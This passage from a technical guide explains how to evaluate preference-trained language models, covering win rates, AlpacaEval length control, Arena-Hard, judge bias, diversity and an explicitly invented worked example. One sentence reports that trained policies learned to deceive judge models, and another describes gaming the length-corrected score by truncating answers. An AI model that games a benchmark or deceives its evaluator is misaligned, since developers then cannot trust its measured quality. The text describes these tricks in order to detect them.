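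The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. If 50 users supplied 20 prompts each, the true margin of error is probably wider, and developers can estimate it by repeatedly resampling users, keeping each user's prompts together. Judging each pair in both orders corrects for position bias, but 500 prompts judged twice still count as 500 in the formula.

Reporting only the best of several checkpoints also inflates results. Suppose a developer compares 20 checkpoints with a baseline on 1,000 prompts each, and all 20 are as good as the baseline. If their errors are independent, the best one will win about 53% of its comparisons on average, rather than 50%. Testing the chosen checkpoint on prompts that weren't used to choose it removes this bias.

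The margin of error also doesn't cover differences between training runs or mistakes by the judge. Random mistakes make improvements look smaller: if a judge reverses a random quarter of its verdicts, a true win rate of 60% becomes 55%. Systematic mistakes can make responses seem better when they haven't improved. A larger test narrows the margin but doesn't correct for these mistakes.

### AlpacaEval 2 and length control

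AlpacaEval 2 has 805 English instructions, which its developers chose to resemble requests to a public demonstration of Alpaca. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. GPT-4 Turbo writes a baseline answer to each instruction. A judge based on the same model then reads both answers in random order and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate.

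The original score strongly rewarded longer answers. GPT-4 Turbo beat its own standard answers 64% of the time when asked to give as much detail as possible, but only 23% of the time when asked to be concise.

To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. With a fixed baseline, it amounts to:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(a_m + b_m \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + c_m d_x\right)$$

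Here $a_m$ is the tested model's general strength against the baseline, and $\Delta$ is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's. The regression divides $\Delta$ by $s$, the standard deviation of these length differences, and $b_m$ measures how much length affects the verdicts. The last term accounts for the difficulty $d_x$ of each instruction. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so an extra 500 tokens matter less when an answer is already much longer. The length-controlled win rate is the regression's average prediction with $\Delta$ set to zero.

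Suppose $a_m$ is 0.1, $b_m$ is 0.5 and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Without the difficulty term, the predicted chance of a win is 62%. With equal lengths it would be 52%, so most of the apparent lead comes from length.

After this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged only from 42% to 52% across the concise, standard and detailed prompts. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

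The correction doesn't remove all of length's influence, and it can be gamed. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate still varied from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. Someone could cheat by cutting most answers to a few characters and leaving intact only those that beat the baseline at a similar length. The regression would then attribute the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues found that this trick raised a GPT-4 score from 3.7% to 25.9%, and that a penalty on the length coefficient reduced the inflated score to 12.2%.

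The regression corrects for length whether the extra text is padding or useful detail. If users wanted a fuller explanation and the longer answer gave one, the correction removes part of a real improvement. Developers should therefore report the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average length together.

### Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard uses harder requests. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and grouped them into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity, complexity and a need for expert knowledge. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics with a low average count, then drew two prompts from each of 250 topics.

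The judge compares the tested model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, originally an early version of GPT-4. It writes its own solution first, then rates its preference on a five-point scale, once for each order of the two answers. A Bradley-Terry model combines these ratings, and resampling them gives a margin of error. Testing one model cost about $20.

They also measured how often each benchmark could distinguish between two models. Among 20 well-known models, the 95% confidence intervals of two models' scores didn't overlap for 87% of pairs on Arena-Hard and 83% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. On MT-Bench the figure was only 23%, even though its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. A benchmark that ranks very different models well can therefore still fail to separate two checkpoints from the same training run, which is the comparison a developer usually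 needs.

Arena-Hard has an optional correction for style, which uses the same kind of regression as the correction for length but adds headings, bold text and lists. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its uncorrected score from 44.5 to 53.5. With the correction, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7.

### A judge that did not make the labels

If the judge that labeled the training pairs also scores the trained policy's responses, the policy gets a higher score for having learned that judge's preferences. A different evaluator is needed to show that the responses improved.

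The choice of judge can change a win rate more than comparison training does. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge Mistral Large against GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large won 28% of the time when Claude 3 Opus was the judge, 33% when GPT-4 Turbo was, and 46% when Mistral Large itself was. All three judges put the five tested models in the same order, so a biased judge may still correctly rank models that are far apart, but it is much less reliable for deciding whether a five-point lead is real.

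A second judge should come from a different model family, and developers should first check that its choices match the preferences they care about. Galatolo and Beloucif used Qwen 3 14B to relabel existing preference pairs. It matched the original label on 90% of pairs from Nectar, a public preference dataset, and 71% from UltraFeedback, but only 47% of Anthropic's human comparisons, which is no better than chance. People also disagree about many of Anthropic's pairs, but a win rate from this judge would still be a poor measure of what Anthropic's labelers wanted.

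Two judge models can share a weakness. Liu and colleagues found that policies that had learned to deceive one judge also deceived GPT-4.1, the default judge in Arena-Hard's second version. Collecting a few hundred blind human comparisons and reading a sample of the answers provide a check that doesn't depend on another language model.

### Tests with checkable answers

Some tests can be scored without judging the quality of the response, so a warm tone or tidy headings don't raise the score. IFEval gives a model explicit constraints, such as a minimum number of words or a required format, and a program checks whether the answer meets them. Mathematics problems and many factual questions have known final answers.

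If the win rate rises while all these scores stay flat, the model may have changed mainly in style. Its responses may be friendlier, longer or more heavily formatted without being more accurate or following instructions better. Flat scores don't prove this, because none of these tests would detect a better-judged message to a neighbour. But the developer then has no evidence of improvement beyond the judge's preference.

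One checkable test isn't enough to show whether responses improved. After DPO, Olmo 3's 7B Instruct model did much better at chat and mathematics but hardly any better on IFEval. The chat and IFEval results alone would suggest that only its style had changed.

Sampling several answers to each question gives more information than sampling one. In their study of Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues found that the base model solved 56% of GSM8K's problems on its first attempt, and the final Think model solved 93%. But every model they tested solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Post-training had mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

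### Prompts unlike the training data

Good results on new users' prompts may not carry over to a new kind of task. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early test of this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They used SFT and then PPO to train LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, and tested it on Reddit posts and news articles. They also tested existing instruction-following models on familiar kinds of request, a more varied public set of requests, and instructions with several steps. GPT-4 compared the answers with reference answers.

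In one study, RLHF generalised better than SFT, especially as test prompts became less like the training data. This supported using comparisons, but the study covered only RLHF with PPO and models from 2023 or earlier.

Later results depend on the algorithm and the model. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the summarization test with newer models and more training methods. All the models in the table were trained only on Reddit data. DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate far more on Reddit than on news, but online methods gave different results.

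| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60% | 36% |
| SFT, then PPO | 44% | 60% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 63% | 59% |

Both online methods greatly improved news summaries, which agrees with the 2023 finding. For Olmo 3 7B, however, the same methods raised the win rate on news summaries only from 39% to about 42%.

The PPO result also shows why a developer should report both the familiar and unfamiliar scores rather than rely on the generalization gap, which is the difference between them. The model did better on news than on Reddit, which makes PPO's gap look excellent, but this is partly because it got worse at Reddit summaries.

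A judge can also miss a model's failure to adapt to a new subject. The model trained with DPO on an engineering forum seemed to do nearly as well on cooking questions, but it often treated them as engineering problems. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for the forum, the model's win rate on cooking fell from 61% to 58%.

### How varied the answers are

A win rate is calculated by comparing answers one pair at a time, so it can't show whether a model gives nearly the same answer every time. To measure variety, researchers sample perhaps 16 answers to each prompt and convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They use the average distance between these embeddings as the variety score.

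Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF substantially reduced variety compared with SFT. In the later summarization experiments, Llama's variety score fell from 0.46 after SFT to 0.24 after DPO. The Olmo 3 study measured the loss of variety at each stage of training, averaged over 15 tasks. The table gives changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

| Olmo 3 7B | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
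|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | -62 | -4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | -38 | -23 | -5 | 34% |

The Think model lost most of its variety before it was trained on any comparisons. The researchers suspect the cause was its demonstrations, which came from only two teacher models. The Instruct model started from the Think SFT checkpoint, regained some variety from demonstrations with more sources, and then lost much of it in DPO. Measuring the change from the base model to the final models would include losses caused by SFT, so the SFT checkpoint is the right baseline for judging the effect of comparisons here too.

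On story prompts, both final models beat the base model more than 97% of the time, but the variety of their responses fell from 0.54 to about 0.20. The Think model's vocabulary grew sharply on the same prompts, so counting distinct words would have wrongly shown an increase in variety for that model.

Some of the lost variety is harmless because it comes from giving fewer wrong answers, which can differ from each other in many ways. When Karouzos and colleagues kept only correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on IFEval, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and less than 10% on HumanEval, a coding test. Losing variety also makes sampling several answers less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4.

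Counting only good answers can reverse the conclusion. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two programs counted as different if their outputs differed. Models trained on preferences produced a larger number of different valid programs than SFT models did. The advantage was clear for reinforcement learning but not statistically significant for DPO alone.

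Among valid programs, the preference-trained models repeated themselves more. Suppose an SFT model writes 32 programs, of which 16 are valid and 12 of those are distinct. A preference-trained model also writes 32, of which 28 are valid and 17 of those are distinct. The preference-trained model produces more distinct valid programs, but they make up a smaller share of its valid programs, 61% compared with 75% for the SFT model.

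Shypula and colleagues also found higher scores for preference-trained models in creative writing, even though their raw measure of difference between stories fell. The score multiplies two stories' quality scores by each other and by how different the stories are. If each story's quality rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the difference halves from 0.6 to 0.3, the score still rises from 0.15 to 0.24. The studies therefore differ mainly in what they count. Someone who samples many programs and keeps the ones that work may benefit from preference training. But a thousand people who each ask for one story may get much the same story, so developers need to measure both the number of good answers and how much those answers vary.

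Measured variety also depends on the sampling temperature and the output format. Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 and the Olmo 3 study at 0.6. A lower temperature makes a model favour its most probable words more strongly, so the two studies' scores aren't comparable. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that models give less varied answers in structured formats such as JSON than in prose, so it makes sense for a developer whose software reads JSON to measure variety in JSON.

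Searching for repeated phrases is a useful extra check. In the experiment where a larger model wrote the chosen news summaries, about 10% of the trained model's summaries followed one template that began with "The article discusses". The larger model used this template about as often, but it appeared in only 0.2% of the reference summaries. The judge missed the pattern because each summary read well on its own.

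Comparison training doesn't have to reduce variety this much. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method that chooses unusual, high-quality answers and rejects common, low-quality ones. In one test, a model trained this way used 35% more distinct words than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and its answers were also of higher quality.

### A worked verdict

The results below are invented. The developer measured win rates on 1,000 prompts from new users and tested the constraints on another 1,000. An answer counts as good if the independent judge rates it acceptable.

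| Invented results | SFT checkpoint | Further SFT on chosen answers | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over the checkpoint, training judge | 50% | 53% | 64% |
| Win rate over the checkpoint, independent judge | 50% | 52% | 58% |
| The same, length-controlled | 50% | 51% | 55% |
| Average length in tokens | 240 | 260 | 350 |
| Constraints met | 68% | 69% | 75% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 55% | 55% | 56% |
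| Good answers out of 16 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Different good answers out of 16 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 4.5 |

The DPO model is better than the checkpoint. The independent judge preferred its responses 58% of the time, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Controlling for response length reduces the model's lead over 50% from 8 points to 5. The training judge's 64% win rate probably overstates the improvement.

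It is less certain that training on the comparisons improved responses more than training on the chosen answers alone would have. After length control, DPO's win rate is 4 points higher than that of further SFT, but the margin of error for the difference is about 4.4 points if the errors in the two win rates are independent. The developer should use the independent judge to compare these two models directly.

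The constraint-following scores are firmer evidence that responses improved. DPO beats further SFT by 6 points, with a margin of error of about 4, so the change probably isn't only in style. But the DPO model's answers are 46% longer than the checkpoint's, and a longer answer meets a minimum word count more easily. If the gain disappears when the developer leaves out minimum-length constraints, it was another effect of length. The mathematics scores show no clear improvement.

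The DPO model gives more good answers than the SFT checkpoint but fewer different ones, so fewer errors can't explain the loss of variety. The DPO model is the better choice for an assistant whose users each read one answer, provided that the constraint result holds up. For a brainstorming tool, the SFT checkpoint is better, because someone who asks for 16 ideas gets six different good ones from it and four or five from the DPO model.
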